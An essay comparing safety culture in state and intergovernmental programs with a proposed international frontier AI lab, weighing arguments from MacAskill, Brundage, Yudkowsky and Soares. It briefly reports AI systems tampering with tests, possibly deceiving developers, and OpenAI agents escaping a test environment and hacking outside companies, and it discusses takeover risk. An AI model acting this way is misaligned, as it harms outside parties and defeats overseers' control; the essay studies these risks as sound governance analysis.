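# Safety culture in large state and intergovernmental projects as evidence about an international AI lab

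## What an international AI project is and what safety culture means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build most of it. Some researchers and politicians want governments to build it instead, in a laboratory that several countries own and run together. One of their motives is concern about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. For example, a system rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Because such systems can do harm that their developers never planned, safety depends heavily on how carefully the developers work.

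No such laboratory exists, so nobody can observe whether public ownership would make one more careful. People who argue about the question rely on the records of other large public technical programs. They usually cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs; the Soviet Union's nuclear reactors; NASA's Space Shuttle; CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva; and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France.

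### A laboratory that several governments oversee

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, defines such a project as one "sponsored by and meaningfully overseen by the governments of multiple countries". MacAskill tentatively favours a joint project but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can do essentially every economically useful task people can do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He notes that this is a much higher bar than some others set. It is also higher than the question of safety requires, since a laboratory would form its habits years before it built such a system. In this report, an international AI project is therefore a laboratory that builds frontier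 AI and that the governments of several countries sponsor and meaningfully oversee.

"Meaningfully" is the hard word to apply in that definition, even to MacAskill's own design. He models it on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that a group of governments founded in 1964. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. The other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, on his provisional list) would share 15% of the equity. Most matters would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. His examples are the aims that developers set for the models, the release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. He does not list halting a training run. It might well count as major,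 but if it did not, the United States could keep a run going over the objections of all the other governments.

The same design has the project contracting out the technical work to one or more companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The engineers in a public laboratory could therefore be the same people who work at those companies now, answering to a different board. MacAskill says he is sure many of the specifics are wrong and that he wanted something concrete enough to criticise. His sketch is useful for judging how careful a joint laboratory would be because it shows that being "international" determines very little about who decides what on an ordinary working day.

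MacAskill would found the project by treaty, which would make it an intergovernmental organisation, meaning a body that states create by treaty and that usually has legal immunities in its host country. CERN and ITER are examples. A project run by one country is not intergovernmental, however much public money it spends. If the United States funded or nationalised a frontier laboratory by itself, no foreign government would have a vote, a seat on the board or a right to see the safety documents. A laboratory under the United Nations is harder to classify. MacAskill treats it as a rival to his coalition of democracies, though his definition, read literally, covers both.

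An agency that only inspects is even less like an international AI lab, because it builds nothing. Proposals for one are usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and checks that states keep their commitments. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, described both an agency and a laboratory. Its agency would monitor and verify, and only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could import enough chips to accumulate large amounts of computing power. Its laboratory would centralise frontier training runs in one facility, and could distribute its models under the agency's supervision.

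Governments have so far shown more interest in an international body that would inspect other organizations' AI laboratories than in one that would run its own. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

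### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

Most talk of a joint laboratory goes on under the label "CERN for AI", and the label is a poor guide to what the speaker wants. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use it. The uses fall into roughly four groups:

- a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial laboratories
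- an international safety institute that tests models
- a way to keep Europe competitive in computing power
- a joint project that builds frontier models

Only the last is an international AI project by definition. A public counterweight could become one if several governments oversaw it and it reached the frontier. A testing institute is in the same category as the inspectors.

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" differ widely. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, describes a well-resourced research institution with considerable autonomy that would build trustworthy AI systems. It takes up a call by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and is motivated mainly by concern about Europe's weakness in technology. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, uses the term for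 a much more drastic plan to merge frontier AI efforts into a single secure, safe and transparent project. His plan would reduce the number of laboratories, while CFG's would add one.

A new laboratory that trails the leaders has strong reason to hurry, while a merged one might have no rivals close behind. Evidence about how public programs behave under competition is therefore much more relevant to forecasts about a new laboratory than to forecasts about a merged one.

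### What governments had agreed to by December 2026

No government appears to have committed itself to a jointly owned frontier laboratory by early December 2026, though Europe came close. *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office, reports that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission on 2 December. EFAI is to be a non-profit research laboratory. Private partners, including the chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group, pledged €800 million over five years. The seven states plan to add 100 million hours a year on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models.

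EFAI's ownership fits the definition rather well. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the states will form a consortium under EU law to pool their computing capacity. The consortium will be the laboratory's shareholder, and the laboratory will hire the researchers and choose the projects.

It fits less well on the frontier. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a joint laboratory for frontier AI models, but the founders' heading is "Beyond Large Language Models", and Libnanews reports that their listed research covers models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science. The scale is also a weak fit. A hundred million GPU hours a year is the output of about 11,400 processors running continuously. MacAskill expects the largest single training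 run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, while EFAI's founders put their first phase at a little over one billion euros, some of it in computing time and engineering help instead of cash.

Much of EFAI was also still a plan. According to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, a Polish account of the launch, the states were still considering their contribution of computing time and setting up the consortium and the laboratory. Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027. EFAI may grow into an international AI project, but in December 2026 it had no director and therefore no safety record to examine.

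CERN has made a modest move into AI. In October 2026 it signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral to build Flare, which CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* describes as a foundation model for collider physics, trained on billions of simulated particle collisions. Flare is intended as a specialised scientific tool, not a general-purpose system, and has no announced budget or timeline.

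### Where the term "safety culture" comes from

Safety culture is the set of habits and attitudes that make an organisation give safety problems the attention they deserve, ahead of output and schedule. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the head of the IAEA, introduced the phrase in 1986 in its summary of the meeting that reviewed the Chernobyl accident, the explosion of a Soviet power reactor that April.

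The group wanted a name for a cause other than a broken part or one person's mistake. Later reviews blamed the operators less than the 1986 review had, which made the need for such a name clearer. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, a safety consultancy's summary, recounts that the operators did put their reactor into a dangerously unstable state. But they did not break certain vital operating rules, because nobody had written those rules. Nor had anyone told the organisation that ran the plant why this type of reactor was so hazardous at low power. More training in the existing procedures would not have fixed that.

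The phrase "safety culture" circulated for five years without an agreed meaning. INSAG defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which specialists call INSAG-4, as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that put the safety of nuclear plants above everything else, so that problems there "receive the attention warranted by their significance". By 2016 the IAEA had replaced the reference to nuclear plants with "issues relating to protection and safety", as ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) records. Other industries adopted the term and defined it in their own ways. *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, lists several of these definitions, including "the way we do things around here", and concludes that no universal definition exists.

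INSAG-4 acknowledges a weakness in its approach. Attitudes are intangible, and every manager who reads a description of a good safety culture will reply, "But this is what we do already". INSAG-4 therefore sets out tangible signs of these attitudes that an inspector should expect to find in a ministry, a head office or a control room. These expectations are the common view of a panel of experts, who did not try to show that plants which meet them have fewer accidents. Hindsight is a further problem, since an investigator can nearly always find a bad culture after a disaster, if only by treating the disaster itself as evidence of one.

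### Four questions to ask of each case

One way around that problem is to ask the same questions about projects that ended well and those that ended badly, and to choose questions for which documents and testimony provide evidence. INSAG-4 provides the material for four such questions.

**Do warnings reach the people who decide?** The group expected large organisations to have internal safety units that report to senior management, and research bodies to bring new findings promptly to whoever is accountable for safety. It also wanted managers to treat errors mostly as something to learn from, and not to punish people in ways that teach them to hide mistakes. For a historical case, this means establishing who knew of a danger, whom they told, and where the message stopped.

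**Authority to stop** is the recognised power of a person or body to halt work on safety grounds. INSAG-4 asks operators to declare that safety overrides production and project schedules where necessary, and it asks individuals to stop and think when something unforeseen comes up, but an engineer who does so may still have no power to stop the reactor. MacAskill's design gives every founding government a physical kill switch for the project's data centres. He means it as a guard against the United States seizing the project, and it is unclear whether a smaller partner would dare to use it over a disputed safety test.

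**Is there outside review?** Outside review means that people who do not work for the project, and do not gain from its going ahead, examine its safety argument. The Chernobyl reactor had exploded during a test, and INSAG asked for a systematic independent examination of special activities such as tests. But it would accept reviewers from "outside the normal chain of command", who can be colleagues from another department. The stricter definition above suits state projects better. INSAG assumed that a government regulates and somebody else operates, and it wanted a certain formality and separateness between the two. When the state owns the project, the regulator and the operator may report to the same minister.

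Schedule pressure is the push to proceed that comes from deadlines, earlier delays and public promises. INSAG wanted enough experienced staff to do safety work without undue haste, and it did not want bonuses to depend on output alone. It also suggested watching how managers talk to staff when safety delays a restart. Public programs seldom pay bonuses for output, but launch dates, anniversaries and ministers' announcements also create pressure to proceed.

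### Why the evidence comes by analogy

No international AI project exists to study, so there are no accident rates, near misses or inspection reports from one. Anyone drawing on older programs has to identify a feature that made a past project careless or careful, such as a secret budget or a regulator with real power, and then argue that a joint AI laboratory would share it. The argument can fail because that feature was not the real cause, or because the laboratory would differ in the respect that mattered.

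| Case | Dates | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946; first bomb test July 1945 | United States, with British and Canadian participation |
| Soviet power reactors | Leningrad accident 1975; Chernobyl accident April 1986 | Soviet Union |
| Space Shuttle | Loss of Challenger January 1986; loss of Columbia February 2003 | United States (NASA) |
| CERN | Founded 1954; Large Hadron Collider first ran September 2008 | European states, by treaty |
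| ITER | Treaty signed 2006; still under construction in 2026 | European Union, United States, Russia, China, Japan, India and South Korea, by treaty |

These five cases are not a random sample. Chernobyl and Challenger are famous because they went wrong, while a well-run state chemical works from the same years is left out because few people have heard of it. The fatal accidents that dominate the debate happened in programs that one government ran alone. The two intergovernmental organisations, CERN and ITER, have done less harm, but neither makes anything that its members are competing to own.

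## The argument that public projects press ahead despite warnings

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite two cases, Chernobyl and Challenger, against a joint AI laboratory. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly every mental task, and they want governments to stop work on it everywhere. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the book's website, explains why they think the ban should cover even a laboratory that many governments ran together.

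They answer that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely, and that the officials running a joint centre would sooner or later approve something they should have refused. Past reactor and spacecraft projects are evidence only about the officials, so it helps to deal with the technology first.

### The alchemists

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an international team of alchemists would fail to turn lead into gold just as surely as a lone alchemist, even if every member backed the same plan. The comparison comes from the book's eleventh chapter, "An Alchemy, Not a Science". According to the website's *Resources for Chapter 11*, the chapter is about how today's laboratories approach alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

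This argument would hold even if the joint laboratory had a perfect safety culture. Good habits make people attend to the warnings they get, but they don't supply a theory that nobody has. Imagine a laboratory where every warning reached the director, where any engineer could halt a training run and where outsiders checked every safety argument. It could still switch on a system with a flaw that nobody knew to look for. (It might also conclude that it didn't know enough and never switch anything on. Then everyone would be safe, but the laboratory would have built nothing.)

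Reactor engineers were arguably better off than AI developers. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), one commenter discusses the point that the Chernobyl reactor at least had a written theory of why it wasn't supposed to explode, which others could read and check.

Guzey, in *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. Alchemy failed for centuries, then became chemistry as its practitioners got better equipment and turned from mystical goals to the systematic study of materials. The alchemists never made gold, but they learned a great deal that was useful. On this reading, a joint institute might be a good place for alignment to make the same change. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the history and still object that no failed alchemical experiment killed everyone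 on Earth, as they think a failure to align a superintelligence would.

### How a failed safety test gets waved through

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument about officials with the claim that the leaders of a joint centre might have to turn down thousands of research proposals, without exception, for what would likely be decades. The leaders would face this task even without a competitor, since Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the same work would be banned everywhere else to give the collaborators the time they need. The estimate depends on the alchemist argument. If researchers found a safe method in five years, the leaders would only have to refuse proposals for that long.

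Yudkowsky and Soares also worry about who would decide whether research goes ahead. A research institute might well end up under a bureaucrat who thinks that approving research is part of the work, or that it would look bad to say no to bright, eager people who guarantee that their idea is safe. This is plausible where the same officials both promote the research and judge its safety. It is less plausible if a government appoints someone whose only task is to look for reasons to refuse, which is roughly why INSAG's nuclear advisers wanted regulators kept apart from operators. MacAskill's kill switches would also help a little. Yudkowsky and Soares think that refusing "might take a rare and brave soul", but if any of nine founding governments can shut down the data centres, only one of them needs such a person.

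Refusing to go ahead is also hard, because the scientists would keep promising enormous wealth and a cure for cancer if the organisation relaxed its caution. People can see that an official has delayed a cure, but not that the official has prevented a catastrophe. This seems to me the strongest step in the argument, and it doesn't depend on evidence from past disasters. It also applies to companies, whose investors have been promised much the same things.

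The last step of the argument is that people press ahead to avoid embarrassment. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the operators at Chernobyl went ahead with their test because they had already aborted it three times, and that NASA's managers launched Challenger after three delays because they thought their job was to launch space shuttles. They conclude from the two cases that "three delays seems to be the human limit". By this argument, if an AI safety test failed three times, people would probably press "go" the fourth time, because that would feel less embarrassing than another postponement.

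They say they are "less confident about our predictions in this domain" because they have spent their careers on machine intelligence and not on bureaucracies. They add that they have read history books.

Their notes complicate the history. For Chernobyl they cite INSAG's later report on the accident, which records that engineers attempted the test in 1982, 1984 and 1985, but attempting a test is different from aborting it. If the engineers ran the earlier tests and got poor results, then the operators in 1986 were under pressure from an unfinished task rather than a series of cautious decisions. According to the same note, the 1986 test was running so late that the operators expected to lose their jobs if they didn't carry it out, which fits the argument better.

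For Challenger they cite the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, which counted three postponements and one scrub (a launch called off on the day). They leave out a postponement from a month earlier, because it followed from delays to another mission and probably put little pressure on anyone. That's a fair choice, but by the commission's count NASA delayed the launch four times, three of them in quick succession in the days just before the accident.

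Those refusals make another explanation possible. Managers may have stopped readily for problems they recognised, and launched because they didn't recognise the one that mattered. If they knew about the danger but were too embarrassed to stop, the project needs someone who has the authority to stop it and whose reputation doesn't depend on the schedule. If they misjudged the danger, it needs outside review by people who would have judged it better.

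A delay is also weaker evidence of danger than a failed safety test. Postponing a launch because of another mission's schedule has no bearing on whether the rocket is sound. If an AI system fails a safety test three times, its developers have three reasons to think it dangerous, and approving it anyway would be worse than going ahead after three ordinary delays. They might still approve it, since they can tell themselves that the test was badly designed, and sometimes they will be right.

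### Rivalry between states

Another version of the argument is that competition with a rival can be enough to make a project press ahead, even when officials have no embarrassment to avoid. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), it urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The copy of *Pacing the Frontier* that akrolsmir saved on 28 July (2026) lists 1,134 signatories, 70 of whom left public comments, including Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI.

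Zhao thinks American laboratories could coordinate fairly easily, and that an arms race with China is the much larger threat. He compares this race to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists, he writes, thought they might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere and ran a test detonation anyway. He fears that governments or companies will similarly take "terribly excessive safety risks in the name of this international arms race". He says this could destroy key infrastructure or lead to the general disempowerment of humanity.

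This is Zhao's own view. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the comments show the signatories disagree with one another.

The example is weaker than the fear it is meant to support. The physicists were worried about nitrogen, not oxygen, and they had calculated the danger before the Trinity test, so the comparison depends on how much doubt the calculation left. The comparison to a race also fits poorly. The project began out of fear of a German bomb, but Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test. The United States was still at war with Japan and had reasons to hurry, but it was no longer in danger of losing a race to Germany.

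Zhao's argument applies to a project that still has competitors, such as MacAskill's coalition, which leaves out China. Yudkowsky and Soares instead imagine a centre that has no competitors because a ban has removed them. Zhao's argument would apply much less to a project that both the United States and China had joined.

Companies also compete, however. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic writes that he has seen the pace of AI put pressure on laboratories to cut corners on safety. Jon Wolverton of Google thinks competition forces them all to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Moving frontier AI from companies to a coalition of governments would replace a commercial race with a geopolitical one. Zhao believes the geopolitical race is more dangerous. He may be right, but one bomb test isn't enough evidence to establish that.

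### Two disasters do not give a rate

Yudkowsky and Soares picked Chernobyl and Challenger because they were disasters. Two cases in which officials went ahead and people died can't show how often public projects press ahead despite warnings. To estimate that, someone would have to list the occasions when engineers in state programs warned of a serious danger, and count how many times officials went ahead.

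Looking only at the two disasters leaves out two kinds of project, and the omissions bias our view in opposite directions. In some projects, officials listened to a warning and stopped. These leave few traces, since a cancelled test doesn't lead to a commission of inquiry, and leaving them out makes public projects look worse than they are. In others, officials ignored a warning and no disaster followed, and leaving these out makes public projects look better than they are. Without a count of both, we can't say how much the two disasters bias our view of public projects, or in which direction.

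In July 2026, OpenAI, a private company rather than a public project, disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reported. So a developer in a fierce race can stop, despite the embarrassment. But OpenAI stopped only after the damage was done, which would have been too late if the damage had been irreversible.

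The book uses examples from both public and private organisations. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching program at the University of Texas, quotes the book's claim that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimised and ignored, with Chernobyl and the *Titanic* as examples. A private shipping line ran the *Titanic*, so if the pattern is real, it applies to organisations generally and gives no reason to expect a public laboratory to do worse than a private one.

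Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the broader objection, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case on parables and analogies. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer, but their objection seems fair here. Chernobyl and Challenger show that a state program full of capable engineers can go ahead when it should have stopped, and that this has happened under two very different political systems. These cases don't show that this usually happens, as the claim that "humans are the sort of creatures that would press 'go'" implies.

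### When one failure is fatal

The best reply is that the rate hardly matters. If a single wrong approval kills everyone, an institution that gets it right nearly every time isn't good enough. Yudkowsky has made this point for years, writing in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Steven Adler, who has worked in AI safety and security for nearly a decade, makes a similar point in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A space agency that loses a probe can try again with a few years' work and hundreds of millions of dollars, but nobody could try again after losing control of a superintelligence.

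How reliable the institution must be for the reply to hold depends on how many fatal proposals it faces. If it wrongly approves each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong approval among *n* fatal proposals is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it errs once in a thousand times, which would be an excellent record for any bureaucracy, and faces a thousand fatal proposals, the chance of disaster is about 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. But if only ten of the proposals would be fatal, an error rate of one in a thousand already gives a chance of about 1%.

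The reply therefore depends on how many of the proposals would kill everyone if approved, which is again a question about AI rather than bureaucracies. Someone who accepts the alchemist argument will think nearly every proposal beyond a certain level of capability is fatal, while someone who expects alignment research to make steady progress will think few are and that most mistakes will be survivable.

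In the discussion under *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, readers quoted several AI safety researchers who are more hopeful. Paul Christiano expects to learn a lot about alignment from trial and error. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct them. Joe Carlsmith notes that developers can still learn from failures that don't end in extinction. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that the question was always whether developers learn enough from earlier failures, not whether they learn anything.

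In a passage that a reader quotes under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book's version of the problem is that developers must align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them, and the alignment must then carry over to the conditions that follow.

Institutions matter on either view, because some organisations learn from small failures better than others. A laboratory that survives a failure could become more careful, or it could conclude that failures are survivable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the second outcome the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a repeated warning sign as acceptable because nothing has gone wrong yet.

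The reply applies equally to private laboratories, which weakens it as an objection to public ones in particular. If even a low error rate is too high for an international centre, it is too high for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say that it doesn't matter who is in charge. Their sharpest remarks about attitudes to risk concern the people building AI now. Transformer's *Book Review* calls their book "particularly incisive" on that subject, but judges its five pages on reactors and Chernobyl misplaced.

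The alternative preferred by people who make this argument would also face pressure to press ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, MIRI) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances until development can go ahead without catastrophic risks, while leaving today's safe uses alone. Refusing everything above a fixed line is probably easier than judging thousands of proposals one at a time, and an enforcement agency wouldn't have a half-finished superintelligence of its own to complete. But its officials would hear the same promises of wealth and cures, and would have to keep saying no for decades.

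If governments can't agree to halt frontier AI development, someone will build it anyway, and even a small difference in error rates between a public and a private laboratory could then matter a great deal.

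## The case for public ownership, and the case that ownership matters little

People who favour a joint public laboratory expect it to make fewer serious mistakes than a company would. A company has to release products before its rivals do and satisfy the investors who paid for its computers. A government-owned laboratory might have to do neither, so its managers could stop work when their engineers were worried.

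Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes the broadest version of the claim. He proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs together, in partnership with companies. He thinks such a project could be more legitimate, secure, safe and peaceful than one led by a big technology company or a single country, and less prone to misuse. Safety is only one of the benefits he lists. MacAskill and Brundage argue the case more fully, but most of their reasons concern racing or the concentration of power, and only a few concern safety culture.

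### Room to slow down

MacAskill wants the joint project to have at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI. Under his draft treaty, members would need the project's approval to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations, and would have to accept checks that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. Non-member countries that also held back from training such models would get cheap access to the project's models and a share of its profits.

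With no rival close behind, the project could pause. MacAskill thinks a pause of even a few months could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI very quickly. He explains in a footnote that AI systems could do safety research by then, so a month's delay would allow far more of it than a month's delay today.

To gain its lead, MacAskill would have the project fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. That would bring AGI sooner, which he would "gladly trade" for more control, including the ability to stop and start. The project would therefore accept more danger early on for the chance to be careful later, which would help only if its officials took that chance. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about officials, the project would reach the dangerous stage sooner and then press ahead.

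Brundage also relies on a large lead, which he says removes the reward for recklessness because a small rival couldn't catch up even by ignoring safety completely. If researchers failed to make the systems safe in time, the project could slow down and turn its people and data centres to useful applications. This is a sensible answer to schedule pressure, because halting the most dangerous work wouldn't leave everyone idle. Brundage accepts that competent outsiders would limit how long the slowdown could last.

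None of this helps a public project whose purpose is to win a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite this recommendation as a sign that Americans believe a race is under way. They argue that racing would weaken safety practices, and that China does not yet appear intent on racing. A laboratory built on the commission's plan would have no shareholders but would still be under pressure to move fast. A project can slow down if it has no close rival, which public ownership can help bring about but doesn't guarantee.

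Governments do have an advantage that doesn't depend on being far ahead. A company that finds a danger can halt its own training, but to halt anyone else's it first has to persuade officials who may not have followed the research. In a government project, the officials who hear the warning can themselves negotiate with other countries.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, builds this into a design for a laboratory under the US government, without taking a position on whether the government should create one. Technical staff would report dangerous capabilities to a board and to named people in the executive branch. A separate division would prepare for diplomacy in case the project discovered a risk it couldn't accept. In a joint laboratory, some of the governments that would have to agree to a slowdown would already be members. China might not be,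 since MacAskill would invite it to join only as a non-founding member. A slowdown without China would be worth much less.

Whether an international lab would be free from investors depends on its design. In MacAskill's design, governments buy equity and take profits in proportion to their contributions, and companies and individuals can buy equity without votes. Brundage leaves open how the project would commercialise its technology. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, and less for science or war, which is a reason to expect commercial pressure. Finance ministers who had paid for an enormous training run would want some income from it. A laboratory funded like CERN, by members who expect physics in return for their contributions, would escape that pressure but might struggle to pay for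 a frontier training run.

### Governments watching one another

A second group of reasons is about who would control the most powerful AI. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar set them out in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). They argue that if an intelligence explosion is large enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, whether or not anyone planned it. In that case, they would rather have governments in charge than a company, because corporate boards were not designed to govern political power. A chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. They would also rather have several governments than one, so that if one became authoritarian the others could oppose it.

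They say this is one reason for such a project, not a complete case, and that it counts only if the world-government scenario is likely enough to take seriously. It is also a reason to fear a careful laboratory as much as a careless one, because a dictator could have an excellent safety culture.

Mutual suspicion might still make a laboratory more careful. A government that distrusts its partners has a motive to read the safety documents closely and little reason to help hide an accident in another member's data centre. MacAskill's voting rules would give such a government some leverage, because major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and any four of the nine founders could together block the release of a model. His draft treaty also requires the project to follow a responsible scaling policy, which sets out the tests and safeguards a developer must complete before it builds or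 releases more capable systems. The policy would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States couldn't write it alone.

Member governments would be imperfect overseers, however. They wouldn't count as outside reviewers, since each would hold a share in the project's profits. They would also do little day-to-day oversight. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that MacAskill's plan gives other countries a say in only a small number of decisions, partly to keep bureaucracy down.

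### Habits inside the laboratory

Of these writers, only Brundage addresses safety culture directly. He compares AI development today to a world in which one person puts up each building alone, without all the necessary expertise, while some award-winning architects warn that a mistake could kill everyone. The best safety engineer and the best security engineer each help only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable system. He would bring them together to work first on securing the computers, then on safety, and only then on much more capable models.

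Brundage also wants everyone in the project to know who can change a model's behaviour. The project would invest heavily in processes for whistleblowers, so that if its leaders made a false claim about their systems, staff who knew better would quickly disprove it. Investigators would establish whether an incident came from poor information sharing or an intention to deceive, and the project would replace its leaders if necessary. He also wants public discussion of how much risk is tolerable, for example whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability.

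Public ownership doesn't produce these good habits, and a company could adopt nearly all of them without it. The main exception is Brundage's proposal that companies test one another's models for dangerous flaws before release. Competitors have little wish to do this, and it might require an exemption from antitrust law. A joint project could organise such testing, but once the companies had merged into one laboratory, the testers would be checking their colleagues' work and would no longer have a rival's eagerness to find faults.

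Some of Brundage's security measures would also work against the culture he wants. He suggests the project keep different technical secrets in separate compartments, so that one leak wouldn't let an outside project catch up. He admits this would cause cultural problems, and might go too far if it made the project impossible for outsiders to trust. An engineer who can see only one compartment may not recognise a danger that comes from two together.

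The rest of Brundage's argument would still hold if the project had a poor safety culture. He thinks even a "relatively reckless" joint effort to scale up AI may be safer than what will otherwise happen. So his argument about racing, however persuasive, isn't evidence that a public laboratory would be careful.

MacAskill gives even less support to the idea. He compares an international project with a project run by the United States alone, with regulated private companies and with a laboratory under the United Nations. The consideration most relevant to how well people would handle a dangerous system counts against the international project, since bureaucracy could lead to incompetence, and incompetence to an AI takeover. In another footnote he says he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the note, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve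 alignment. He still tentatively prefers the international project, mostly because it would allow more time and divide power.

### Why ownership may decide little

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one Western project with several, some of which could be public. It still bears on MacAskill's and Brundage's proposals, because both would concentrate frontier development in one place. Hadshar and her co-authors find it very unclear whether that would be good, but their best guess is that it would be bad overall because of the power it would concentrate.

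They think a single project would reduce racing less than it first appears. Teams inside it could still race one another, and regulation could reduce racing between separate companies. Competition also leads companies to examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A single project would lose these incentives, and fewer people outside it would have the technical knowledge to expose wrongdoing. MacAskill's comparison leaves out this weakening of outside review.

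They are also unsure about China. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen its lead and give it more time to pause. But China might respond by pooling its own, and a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, however far ahead it was.

Hadshar and her co-authors conclude that the difference between having one project and having several is smaller than the difference between good and bad versions of either. They therefore advise improving whichever one arises. A single project could be limited to initial training and safety testing, and required to share models close to its best with private companies. If there are several projects, any attempt to train a much more capable system could require approval from a central body. Some work would help in both cases, such as developing methods for checking that nobody has secretly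 made an AI system loyal to themselves.

The advice is sensible, but the comparison behind it rests on judgement rather than measurement. It also depends on how risky misalignment is. Hadshar and her co-authors put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimate, and they accept that a higher figure could change their answer.

Their view that governments could fairly easily regulate a race between Western companies now looks weaker, and they had listed it as something they might have wrong. Two years later, Rendall and colleagues describe an administration in Washington determined to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning a race with China. If governments won't regulate the companies, a well-run public laboratory should be compared with private ones as they now operate. But the same officials might run the public laboratory,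 and if they dislike safety rules for companies, they may not impose them on their own laboratory.

An engineer who tested spacecraft and worked on supply missions to the International Space Station takes a similar view in *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website. The engineer argues that any organisation working near the limits of engineering needs a strong safety culture, and asks developers of general-purpose AI to leave enough time for safety in their schedules.

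The essay's best example is a government program. The US Navy created SUBSAFE, a system for certifying that submarine hulls are sound, after it lost the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. SUBSAFE teaches people to question what they are told and to criticise their own work. The Navy has not lost a certified submarine since. It did lose the *Scorpion*, which had not been certified, in 1968. The engineer blames schedule pressure and a weak commitment to the new program, but nobody has established for certain why the *Scorpion* sank. NASA was studying SUBSAFE to improve its own safety work just before it lost the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003.

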